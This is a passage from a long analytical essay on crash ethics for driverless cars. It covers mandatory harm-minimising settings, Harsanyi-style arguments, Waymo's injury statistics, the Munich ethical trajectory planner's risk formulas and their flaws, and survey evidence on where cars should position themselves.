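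Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state has to intervene. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the maxim they would write into an industry standard: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

Other philosophers would give owners some say. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, describes two such proposals. Jason Millar thinks a car should act on its owner's ethical outlook, and Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues propose an "ethical knob" that the current user can turn. Patrick Lin called owner-chosen settings a "terrible idea", since some owners might choose on racist grounds. Nyholm suggests a compromise in which the law sets limits but people may choose to be more altruistic than it requires. Gogoll and Müller's argument gives no reason to forbid this extra altruism, at least when the person choosing it is alone in the car.

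### Harsanyi's equal chances

Once the state is going to impose a rule, the argument for choosing the one that harms the fewest people is that nobody knows which position they will occupy in a future crash. Each person should therefore assume they are equally likely to be in any of them, and so this rule gives each person the best chance of escaping harm.

Hübner and White point out that the economist John Harsanyi had used almost the same reasoning to defend utilitarianism. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing how to distribute goods in a community of $N$ people, with a chance of $1/N$ of ending up in each position. If $U_i$ is the utility of position $i$, the chooser's expected utility is

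$$EU = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\,U_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} U_i$$

The right-hand side is the community's average utility, so a self-interested chooser makes the same choice as a utilitarian. If death counts as −1 and survival as 0, the formula gives the life-counting rule.

The two arguments differ in why the chooser is ignorant. Harsanyi treats ignorance as a moral requirement that makes the choice fair, while Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about road users. Suppose Johanna knows that she nearly always drives alone. Harsanyi can tell her to ignore this, as a fair judge would, but she then needs a reason to be fair as well as a reason to look after herself. Gogoll and Müller can't, so their conclusion holds for her only if her chances really are equal.

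Even with equal chances, the argument for minimising deaths depends on people maximising expected utility. Someone who considered only the worst position would reject the mandatory rule in the three-person case, because the person riding alone is certain to die under it but has an even chance of surviving if all the cars are selfish. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that a strict egalitarian facing the original trolley case should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people a 50% chance. Selfish cars also equalise the chances, though by accident, and cause an average of half a death more per crash than the mandatory rule.

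### Who gets the benefit

In the three-person case, the mandatory rule cuts the average risk of death by a third, but it doubles the risk for someone who always rides alone, from an even chance among selfish cars to certainty. Someone who always shares a car is safe under the rule. A person who is in the emptier car a fraction $q$ of the time has a risk of $q$ under the rule and 1/2 without it, and so is worse off under the rule whenever $q$ is above 1/2.

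A defender could reply that the stakes are tiny because such crashes are rare, and that most people drive alone in some years and with a family in others. The state could also compensate lone drivers with cheaper insurance. These are reasonable answers, and plenty of good laws benefit people unequally. But a defender who relies on them is no longer claiming that the rule is in everyone's interest *ex ante*, judged by each person's prospects before the event, only that it is good on average. A lone driver who was not already a utilitarian could reject that argument.

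Even people who never ride in cars and always walk alone lose nothing if the law replaces selfish cars with harm-minimising ones. A selfish car hits a pedestrian whenever that protects its occupants, whereas a harm-minimising car does so only when the pedestrians would suffer less harm than the occupants. But other settings are possible besides Gogoll and Müller's two. Someone who walks every day along a fast road would do better under a rule that forbids a car to leave the road and hit people who were in no danger. Under the harm-minimising rule, a car with four occupants may steer onto the pavement to avoid a barrier.

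Hübner and White think that the law should protect bystanders, people who are not in danger until the machine acts to save others. They would still have the machine minimise harm among the people already involved in the crash. In a footnote, Gogoll and Müller left open whether "all people affected" includes pedestrians. According to Hübner and White, Gogoll and Müller's argument provides no principled way to leave bystanders out of the count, because someone who chooses without knowing her position might turn out to be a bystander.

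However, it is not obvious who is a bystander. Hübner and White offer two tests without choosing between them. Under the first, people are uninvolved if they would be unharmed if the car took no action. Under the second, they are uninvolved if, like customers at a roadside café, they have not accepted the dangers of traffic. The driver in the next lane is uninvolved under the first test but involved under the second, so the tests give different results for one of the most common places a car might swerve.

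They also raise an objection that applies even when everyone is equally exposed to the risk. In John Harris's "survival lottery", everyone receives a number. Whenever transplants could save two or more patients and no organs are available, a computer draws a number and doctors kill the person who holds it for the organs. Each member of the public is more likely to gain a transplant than to be killed for one, so the reasoning behind the mandatory setting would also justify the lottery, which most people find monstrous. The comparison shows that better odds for everybody aren't enough to justify killing someone, though it doesn't prove that a car may never turn towards a smaller group.

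Utilitarians usually reject the lottery because of the terror it would cause. Bracanović replies that people would also live in fear of cars programmed to sacrifice whoever was outnumbered. That fear is speculative, since ordinary traffic already kills people at random and people still go out. Bracanović considers this objection and says that the argument is conceptual and is not a prediction of how people would feel. Bracanović proposes giving cars no rule for choosing between lives. But Hübner and White observe that a car in an unavoidable crash will do something, whether or not its makers planned it. Only braking in lane may be the better policy, but it still affects who is likely to die, because the car will hit whoever is in front of it.

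### Six careless pedestrians

*Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016), by Hevelke and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, examines a similar proposal, in which the car's program responds to an unavoidable accident by weighing potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries. It considers difficulties including higher risk for particular groups, perverse incentives, fairness, and the danger of using victims as mere means to save others.

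*Ethical Non-comparability* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld 2022) later illustrated two of these problems with an example. Six people walk into the road without looking, and a car can avoid them only by seriously injuring its occupant or a pedestrian on the pavement. If hitting the six would do more harm, a program that minimises injury sends the car towards one of the others. An innocent person is then injured because the six were careless, and this is not simply bad luck, because someone programmed the car to do it. The example also undermines equal exposure, because a person who always looks before crossing will seldom be one of the six but might well be the one on the pavement.

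The other example is a car that steers towards the best-protected vehicle within reach because its occupants are the most likely to survive. This minimises injuries in the crash, but buyers who knew about it would have less reason to pay for a safe car.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld hold that one life can never be weighed against another, or against any number of injuries. They also claim that driver-assistance systems could provide all the safety benefits of automation. The principle is serious, but the claim about driver assistance looks wrong. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only a quarter of all crashes. Its own cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes of all kinds than human drivers.

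### One rule in every car

If the law makes every car swerve to avoid groups, pedestrians may come to rely on it, and some might exploit it. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, considers someone who steps in front of a car to make it swerve. It suggests that if software can't tell this person from an innocent one, perhaps all cars should carry on regardless, and adults should be warned even more firmly to keep children away from roads. That would deter the culprits but also kill children who ran out after a ball, so a utilitarian would need to know how many there were of each. Braking hard in lane is a better answer wherever there is room to stop. People could still exploit it, but they would mostly just delay others.

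Ordinary carelessness is probably a bigger problem than malice. If a car kills one person to save five, the rule reduces deaths unless it makes such emergencies at least five times as common, which seems unlikely. If the car kills one to save two, doubling the number of emergencies is enough to cancel the benefit. Whenever the car swerves, it kills someone other than the people who became careless.

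The loss of buyers could matter more. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a driverless car if the law fixed its crash setting than if they could choose it themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues had already raised the risk that such a law could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. Takaguchi and colleagues call this risk the "utility paradox".

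The law could increase deaths even if it put off only a few buyers. Suppose that driverless cars cause 90% fewer deaths than ordinary ones, roughly what Takaguchi and colleagues told their participants, and that half of all cars are driverless. If ordinary cars alone would have killed 100 people, this mix would kill 55. Now suppose that a mandatory setting prevents a tenth of the deaths that driverless cars still cause, which is generous given how rare real dilemmas seem to be. If the law also reduces the driverless share from 50% to 49%, the total is 55.4, slightly more than without the law.

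Julian Savulescu has argued on both sides of this question. In 2021 Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane called for legislation to stop people free-riding on others' sacrifices, and wrote that the state could offer incentives to people reluctant to buy the more ethical car, or even coerce them. The following year Savulescu, writing with Takaguchi, concluded that some choice of settings might be best. The two positions are compatible if coercion is politically impossible or would do more harm than good.

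When every car has the same software, many cars can also make the same mistake at once. In December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation put out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked a remote team for confirmation before going on. The requests came in faster than the team could clear them, and cars stood with their hazard lights blinking, several at the same junctions. None crashed and nobody was hurt. Waymo later reported that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that night.

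Stopping to ask is sensible for one car, but it became a nuisance because many cars did it together. A flaw in how the cars estimate harm would also affect many of them at once. If the software underestimated how badly a certain kind of impact injures a cyclist, every car would pass cyclists a little too close until someone noticed. Human drivers make worse mistakes, but they don't all make the same one at the same time. Adding up expected deaths doesn't capture this difference. A thousand cars that each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person produce one expected death, and so does a shared fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a thousand people at once. However, one software update can correct the whole fleet, and there is no equivalent for human drivers.

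### Putting the side effects in the sum

A utilitarian can reply that reckless pedestrians, lost sales and shared faults are objections only because they cause harm, which a utilitarian calculation is meant to count. If a rule that minimises deaths in each crash leads to more deaths overall, a utilitarian who counted all the harm would reject it.

This works as a defence of utilitarianism, but it doesn't help a car decide what to do. With one second left, a car can estimate speeds and perhaps the chance of a fatal injury, but not how a swerve today will affect the way people cross roads next year, or how many buyers will read about the crash and keep their old car. Each effect is tiny in any single case and large only across millions of trips, so even a good estimate would be too small to distinguish from the noise.

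Regulators and manufacturers are better placed than the car to calculate how to save the most lives. They can compare cities, track sales, test a software change on part of a fleet and observe what pedestrians do. But the rule that saves the most lives need not require the car to count lives. It could be a fixed distance for passing cyclists, for example. Hübner and White argue that a car with fixed constraints, such as never swerving into a neighbouring lane, is easier for other road users to predict and for investigators to understand than one that optimises freely. Gogoll and Müller's maxim could be an instruction to the people who write the standard or to the car's software, but their argument about prior risk supports the first reading much better.

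### A fleet's record and a choice of victim

There is now good evidence about whether one driverless fleet reduces harm overall. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's safety page compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities:

| Type of crash | Crashes avoided | Reduction |
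|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 55 | 95% |
| Any injury | 841 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 87 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 56 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 36 | 82% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself from crash reports that it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and anyone can download the data. Its researchers used the same methods in an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, in which Waymo reports a 92% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. The benchmark accounts for the parts of each city where the cars drive most and, for injury crashes in general, for those that human drivers never report.

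The comparison is limited because it leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because even 271 million miles are too few for a meaningful comparison. Still, these limits are unlikely to fully explain reductions this large, and anyone who wants fewer people hurt has a strong reason to want more of these cars in the cities where they already run. Earlier, when the fleet was driving about four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing a serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, keeping the cars off the road for a year while officials agreed on a crash setting would mean about 45 more such crashes.

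None of this is evidence for choosing victims by number. The company designs its cars to avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and distraction, and they have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. These gains come from avoiding crashes. Over the 271 million miles, the cars had only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even if one of the three had involved a choice between victims, the opposite choice would hardly have changed the record, so two fleets with opposite rules for dilemmas could have the same statistics for years.

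Cars that reduce total deaths can also divide the remaining deaths unfairly. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine two companies whose cars both eliminate 80% of road deaths. With the first company's cars, the remaining deaths are split equally between passengers and pedestrians. With the second's, nine pedestrians die for every passenger. Customers would flock to the second company. The two companies are equal on a count of lives, even though the second's cars are more dangerous to pedestrians. Waymo's figures are reassuring, since injuries to people outside the car have fallen about as steeply as injuries overall. But the figures are grouped by type of road user, so they don't show whether people on their own fare worse than people in groups.

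Counting lives to make a fleet safer also differs morally from counting them to decide whom to sacrifice. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five can welcome a fleet that crashes less often, because nobody has to be sacrificed for it. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld want digital technology to protect life on the roads, and object only to weighing one life against another.

The fleet data couldn't settle the matter even with many more miles, because the federal reports record only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt. A crash that killed five people would add one crash to Waymo's total, the same as a crash that killed one.

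## How the Munich planner adds up risk

A law requiring every car to minimise harm would need software that could quantify harm. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp wrote such software at the Technical University of Munich and released the code. They describe it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Geisslinger's 2024 doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives more detail and most of the test results.

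The program is a trajectory planner, which repeatedly picks a car's path for the next few seconds. It adds up the risks to everyone nearby, then adjusts the total for equality, responsibility and the worst possible injury. The team agreed with an expert group of the European Commission that no single principle would be enough. Geisslinger also tested the planner using only the sum of risks, which gives some idea of how much the adjustments matter.

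### From a path to a risk

At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths, groups them by whether they are acceptable, scores the paths in the best group and sends the car along the one with the lowest score. To generate the paths, it varies the car's speed and position across the road two seconds ahead, and draws a smooth curve to each combination. Geisslinger found that looking further ahead took more computing but did not improve the planning much.

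For every path, the planner estimates the chance of hitting each road user. A neural network called Wale-Net predicts each road user's position at every tenth of a second. Each prediction is a bell-shaped probability distribution centered on the most likely position. The part of the distribution that overlaps the car's outline gives the probability of a collision at that moment.

The calculation allows for only one kind of error, uncertainty about how the people already detected will move. It leaves out the chance that the car has detected someone who isn't there or missed someone who is, so the planner would treat a false alarm as a real person. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* used the same prediction network and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident about the first moments. The paper switched to a simpler model when a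 prediction broke the limits on acceleration. Overconfidence makes the predicted spread too narrow, so a path just outside it looks safer than it is.

The planner also has to estimate the harm that a collision would do. For road user A in a collision with road user B, it first works out how much A's velocity would change:

$$\Delta v_A = v_{\text{rel}} \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed of one road user relative to the other, which depends on how fast each is going and on the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car doing 10 metres per second hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The harm to each is then

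$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The team fitted the constants to American crash records, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for people outside them. The constant $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. $H$ is the estimated probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse.

The planner doesn't count deaths. A collision that was certain to cause a serious but survivable injury would get the same score as one that was certain to kill. The team chose this because they did not want to decide whether death is always worse than a lifelong disability. The planner also doesn't count people, because it can't tell how many are in another vehicle. A full minibus and a car with only a driver each add one risk to the sum.

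Multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm gives a risk for each moment, and the planner keeps the highest:

$$R(u) = \max_t\; p(u,t)\,H(u,t)$$

where $u$ is the path and $t$ the time. Taking the maximum is a shortcut. A car that runs close beside a cyclist for the full two seconds gets the same score as one that comes equally close for an instant. The team's reason is that the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments depend on each other, so the planner can't combine them as if they were separate risks.

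### A ceiling on risk

The planner sorts the paths into four ranked groups. The lowest group contains paths the car physically can't follow, the second contains paths that lead into a collision, the third contains paths whose risk exceeds a ceiling called the *maximum acceptable risk*, and the highest contains the valid paths. The planner always chooses from the highest group that isn't empty.

Its cost function, the formula that scores each path, depends on the group. For valid paths,

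$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{risk}} + J_{\text{comfort}} + J_{\text{mobility}}$$

where the mobility cost rises as the car falls behind the progress it is supposed to make. If there are no valid paths, the planner drops comfort and mobility and considers risk alone. The ceiling is therefore not an absolute limit. The car still has a path to follow when every option is dangerous, which a safe default has to provide, but it can't exceed the ceiling merely to save time.

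Geisslinger simulated a car stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road, with trucks coming the other way. Without a ceiling on risk, the car overtook, because it accepted more risk the further its speed fell below its target. With the ceiling set at 1 in 10 million, it stayed behind the scooter, although no rule about overtaking or safe distances required this. When the planner looked one second ahead instead of two, it couldn't assess the danger of overtaking properly and might have started a manoeuvre it would otherwise have rejected.

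Nobody has decided what the risk ceiling should be on real roads. According to the preprint, this is a question for society, and the risk from human drivers today is a first indication, though people will probably demand more safety from driverless cars.

### Four terms in one formula

The risk part of the cost function is itself a weighted sum:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - w_BJ_R$$

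(Readers may come across a text of the preprint in which the last term is a second $J_B$. The explanation around the formula, and the version posted in July 2022, show that it should be $J_R$.) With $n$ road users, including the car itself, the four terms are

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_iR_i$$

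The total-risk term $J_B$ is the sum of everyone's risk divided by the number of road users. The equality term $J_E$ is the average gap between the risks of two road users, taken over all pairs. The worst-off term $J_M$ depends only on the worst injury anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely it is. Because harms are much larger numbers than risks, the team raises this term to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1 to shrink it.

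The responsibility term $J_R$ reduces the weight of people who created the danger. Each road user has a responsibility value $r_i$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The planner works out the area a road user could reach while obeying the law, and assigns them responsibility for any possible collision outside it. Drivers also get a small value for bringing a heavy, fast machine onto the road. The term explicitly departs from equal weight, so six people who walked into the road without looking would count for less than six who were crossing on a green light. The planner can't detect why they walked into the road, and the preprint concedes that someone running for their life is different from someone who is careless.

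The preprint says that the planner will never try to increase the risk to a responsible person, but its formula doesn't guarantee this. The total-risk term divides by $n$, while the responsibility term does not, so a person's risk enters the two terms together with the coefficient

$$w_B\left(\frac{1}{n} - r_i\right)$$

This is negative whenever $r_i$ is greater than $1/n$. If $w_B$ is 1 and there are ten road users, including a jaywalker whose $r_i$ is 0.5, raising the jaywalker's risk by 0.01 lowers the sum of these two terms by 0.004. In his thesis, Geisslinger recognises the danger of a car that seeks to punish people, and prevents it by dividing the responsibility term by $n$ as well. The coefficient then becomes $w_B(1 - r_i)/n$, which can't be negative. The mistake didn't affect the results, because the team left responsibility out of its simulations.

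### What the adjustments changed

The planner still needed weights for its principles. The preprint weighted them equally as an example and left the real choice to a future social consensus. Geisslinger later ran an online survey in which 247 people each answered nine questions. Each question offered two options, and each option gave two imaginary people a probability of being hurt and a severity of injury. The weights that best fitted the respondents' answers averaged 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality.

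The sample was mostly young, male and German, and individuals varied widely. But a mixture of the three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 81% of respondents, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. Many respondents evidently cared about both the total and something else.

The team tested the planner on 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. The preprint compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard planner with no risk term. The thesis repeated the comparison with the survey's weights and also ran each principle separately. The table shows the total harm from all the simulated crashes, on the scale where 1 is the worst possible result for one road user.

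| Planner | Car itself | Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar (included in others) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

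Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner nearly halved total harm, since a car that avoids crashes for its own sake also spares whoever it would have hit. Minimizing the plain sum of everyone's risk instead cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.58, and increased harm to the car by only 0.35. This result supports adding up risk, because a selfish car endangers people outside vehicles most, and the sum protected them without any special term for fairness.

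Adding the other two principles changed little. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by another 0.08 and total harm rose by 0.31. A single bad crash can add almost 1 to these figures, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Adding a ceiling on risk had a much larger effect than changing how the planner balanced the three principles, because the planner stopped trading risk against progress once no path was below the ceiling. When Geisslinger added a ceiling to the combined planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00 at the best setting, 1 in 100,000. Lowering the ceiling to 1 in a million raised the harm to 12.73.

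That last result is probably due more to the simulation than to caution. The other road users followed fixed scripts and never reacted to the car, so they could drive into it if it slowed down or stopped. The scenes were also far more dangerous than ordinary traffic. In a 2023 competition using scenes from the same collection, the winning planners solved between 36% and 50% of them. The simulation results are useful for comparing planners under the same conditions, but not for estimating how many people each would hurt on a real road.

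### A crowd makes each person cheaper

Dividing total risk by the number of road users, $n$, can change the choice of path only when the planner compares risk with something it doesn't divide, such as lost time. Every path in a scene has the same $n$, so on this term alone the path with the lowest average risk also has the lowest total.

Suppose one pedestrian faces a risk of 0.01 and nobody else faces any. If the pedestrian is the only road user in the count, this adds 0.01 to the total-risk term. If the count includes nine other road users, it adds 0.001. Suppose also that slowing down would remove the risk but add a mobility penalty of 0.002, however many road users there are. By this calculation, the car should slow down in the first case and carry on in the second, even though the pedestrian is in the same danger in both.

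The equality term doesn't correct this. When one person faces a risk $R$ and everyone else faces none, it equals $2R/n$, where $n$ is the number of road users, so it shrinks at the same rate. The car always counts itself, so the smallest realistic $n$ is two. With the survey's weights, the two terms add up to about 0.0038 for two road users and 0.0008 for ten, and a delay penalty of 0.002 still falls between those totals.

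Two other parts of the planner offer some protection. The worst-off term doesn't shrink in a crowd, so it still favors slowing down if that would make the worst injury less severe. The ceiling helps more, because a risk of 0.01 is ten times the highest ceiling Geisslinger tested, and the planner would reject the path if it had a valid alternative. But risks below the ceiling are diluted in the same way, and those are the ones the planner weighs against time.

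The formula has a similar effect when everyone is in danger. If ten people each face a risk of 0.01, the expected harm is ten times what it would be for one person, but the average is still 0.01. The car would therefore accept no more delay to protect all ten than to protect one. The team divided by $n$ so that a single set of weights would work in both busy and quiet scenes, which is a reasonable engineering aim. A utilitarian would object that ten equal risks should count ten times as much as one. The simplest remedy is to add up the risks without dividing, although the designer would then have to reset the weight given to delay.

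### Equality by making someone worse off

Suppose a car with one passenger is near a cyclist whose risk is 0.05 whatever the car does. The passenger's risk is 0.01 on one path and 0.05 on the other. The second path is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist.

| | Passenger 0.01, cyclist 0.05 | Both 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Total-risk term (average) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Equality term (gap) | 0.04 | 0 |
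| Sum with equal weights of 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Sum with the survey's weights | 0.021 | 0.027 |

With equal weights, the planner takes the second path and endangers the passenger without benefiting anyone. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. The worst-off term makes no difference if the worst possible injury is the same on both paths, as when the second makes a collision more likely but no more violent. The ceiling doesn't help either, because both paths are far above it and the planner then ranks them by risk cost alone.

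With the survey's weights, the planner takes the first path, as it should. In general, raising the lowest risk by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta/n$ to the total-risk term and subtracts $2\delta/n$ from the equality term. Other things being equal, the planner will therefore level down whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$. The survey's average weights are well below that limit, with $w_E$ at 0.117 and $w_B$ at 0.535, but the equal weights in the preprint's own test are above it. The preprint also considers letting individual users set the weights.

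The simulations give weak evidence of the same effect. Compared with the total-risk planner, the planner that used only equality increased harm to the car by 5.42 and reduced harm to everyone else by just 0.08. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists fell by 0.69, but harm to people in other vehicles rose by most of that amount. Someone who thinks the most exposed road users deserve extra protection could give their risks more weight directly, which would help them without ever rewarding the car for endangering its own passenger.

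### Principles that disagree

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) is a comment on the planner, published in the same journal. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that they may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

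The worst-off term seems vulnerable to the first complaint. The team took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed giving priority to the worst-off when designing the basic institutions of a society. Choosing a path by the worst possible injury, however improbable, is a very different use of the idea. On its own, the term also led to almost as much harm as having no risk term.

The second complaint is true, and Geisslinger's thesis gives three examples. In each, two people face some probability of a harm rated from 0 to 1.

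| Option A | Option B | Principles choosing A | Principles choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other is safe | Each has a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | Total risk | Equality, worst-off |
| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other is safe | Equality | Total risk, worst-off |
| They are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Each has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | Worst-off | Total risk, equality |

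Geisslinger suggests that many people would find option B more intuitive in every case, and concludes that no principle should decide alone. The second case is beyond dispute. The first is a fair challenge to adding up risk, because the total is only slightly lower for option A (0.5 against 0.6) and one person bears all of it. The third is much less clear. The totals are 1.1 and 1.0, and a cautious person might well accept two moderate injuries to avoid an even chance of the worst. With the survey's weights, the combined planner picks option A in the third case.

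The principles can conflict, just as speed and comfort do in every planner, and this isn't a defect in itself. In most of the simulated scenes, the different principles selected paths that were hard to tell apart, although in a few the paths ended more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. The conflicts show that much of the moral judgement lies in choosing the weights. Two companies could both advertise a planner that considers total risk, equality and the worst-off, but their cars could treat a cyclist quite differently because they weight those principles differently.

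### Whose estimate goes into the sum

The Munich planner adds up the car's own estimates of everyone's risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, from February 2026, argues that a car should also consider how the danger looks from other road users' positions. A collision may be worse for one side than for the other, as when a car hits a truck. The two sides may also have different information. For example, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot can see her, but she may not know it is there.

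Suppose the car can cut in ahead of her now or wait, and that waiting counts as 4 units of harm. These figures are invented, and the unit is expected harms per million manoeuvres. The car estimates the risk of cutting in at 1 for its own passenger and 1 for her, a total of 2, so it cuts in. Based on the information she has, her own risk might be 6. If the car used her figure instead of its own estimate for her, the total would be 7 and it would wait. Both calculations give each person equal weight and add up the risks. They differ only in whose beliefs supply the probabilities, and an instruction to minimise everyone's expected harm does not specify whose to use.

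The researchers built a planner with three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic setting minimises the risk from the perspectives of the others, and the collective setting averages the two:

$$J_{\text{collective}} = \frac{J_{\text{egoistic}} + J_{\text{altruistic}}}{2}$$

The researchers ran the planner on 683 simulated scenes, of which 547 were T-junctions and the rest were merges and stretches of an American highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At one junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let it pass first. The altruistic setting gave the worst overall results. It put the car in much more danger and often protected others little more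 than the collective setting did. This somewhat supports giving the car's passengers the same weight as everyone else.

Considering other people's perspectives didn't always make the car more cautious. When the researchers assumed that other people could predict the car's movements well, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two merging vehicles. When the researchers assumed those predictions were less certain, the car slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

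The paper says that the Munich planner doesn't account for differences between road users in how severely a collision would harm them or in what they know. The criticism about severity seems too harsh, since the planner's harm formula gives very different results for a pedestrian and a car in the same collision. The paper is right about information, because the planner has no estimate of what the other driver knows.

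The percentages measure estimated risk, not crashes. The other road users in these simulations didn't react to the car, so their ignorance of its plans could never cause a collision. The researchers also set the level of that ignorance by hand, because good models of it barely exist yet. On a real road, a driver who hasn't noticed the car may move into its path and endanger them both. A utilitarian might say that the car should include that possibility in its own best estimate and use the same estimate for everyone. The car would then still account for what others can see, which is the useful part of the proposal, without treating a mistaken belief about risk as a risk.

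### Penalties multiplied by probabilities

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich harm model and its total-risk, equality and worst-off terms to train a driving program on recorded traffic. The program also gains 25 points for arriving, loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. These points are meant to teach it to drive and not as moral values, but they influence what it learns alongside the ethical terms.

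Less public evidence exists about what companies do. A patent by Teller and Lombrozo (2015), *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, sets out the method behind the table of penalties that Goodall reproduces. In the table's example, a Google car calculates whether to move to see a traffic light hidden by a truck. Besides crashes, the patent's list of bad events includes annoying the people in other vehicles and even the time spent on the calculation.

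The patent also departs from equal weight by allowing a crash with a police car or an ambulance to have a greater magnitude than a crash with another vehicle. A utilitarian could defend this for an ambulance on its way to a patient, since the crash would also harm the patient.

Like the Munich planner, the patented method limits risk, but its limit rises with the usefulness of the information the car expects to gain. In one example, knowing the colour of the light is worth 100 points, and changing lanes raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60% to 90%, so the move is worth 30 points. If the risk is too high, the car can try a smaller version of the move and calculate again. Because the limit has no fixed ceiling, a large enough benefit could justify any level of danger.

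The patent is evidence that Google engineers were thinking about risk as a sum of penalties by 2012, when they filed the original application. It doesn't show that any car on the road works this way, because companies patent many methods they never use. It covers moves a car makes to see better and doesn't address whom to hit when a crash is unavoidable.

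## The lone driver beside a full car and the rider with a helmet

The Munich planner can't detect how many people are in another vehicle, so it gives a full minibus no more room than a lone driver. If cars one day broadcast how many people they carry, a planner could count the people on either side of it and keep closer to the car with fewer. Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany where a driverless car should drive in that situation.

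### Ninety-nine positions

Each participant in the December 2021 online survey saw one of 29 traffic scenes, in which a driverless car was travelling between two other road users. The participant could drag the car to any of 99 positions. Moving it closer to a vehicle made a collision with that vehicle more likely, and the overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle position. Participants had to assume that the chance of a crash was very small, that the car couldn't hit both vehicles, and that a crash would kill everyone in it.

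When the other two cars held one person each, participants left the driverless car almost exactly in the middle. As the number of passengers in one car rose, they moved the driverless car away from it by about 2.2 positions for each increase of one in the ratio between the two passenger counts. Going from one passenger to five therefore shifted the driverless car by nearly nine positions.

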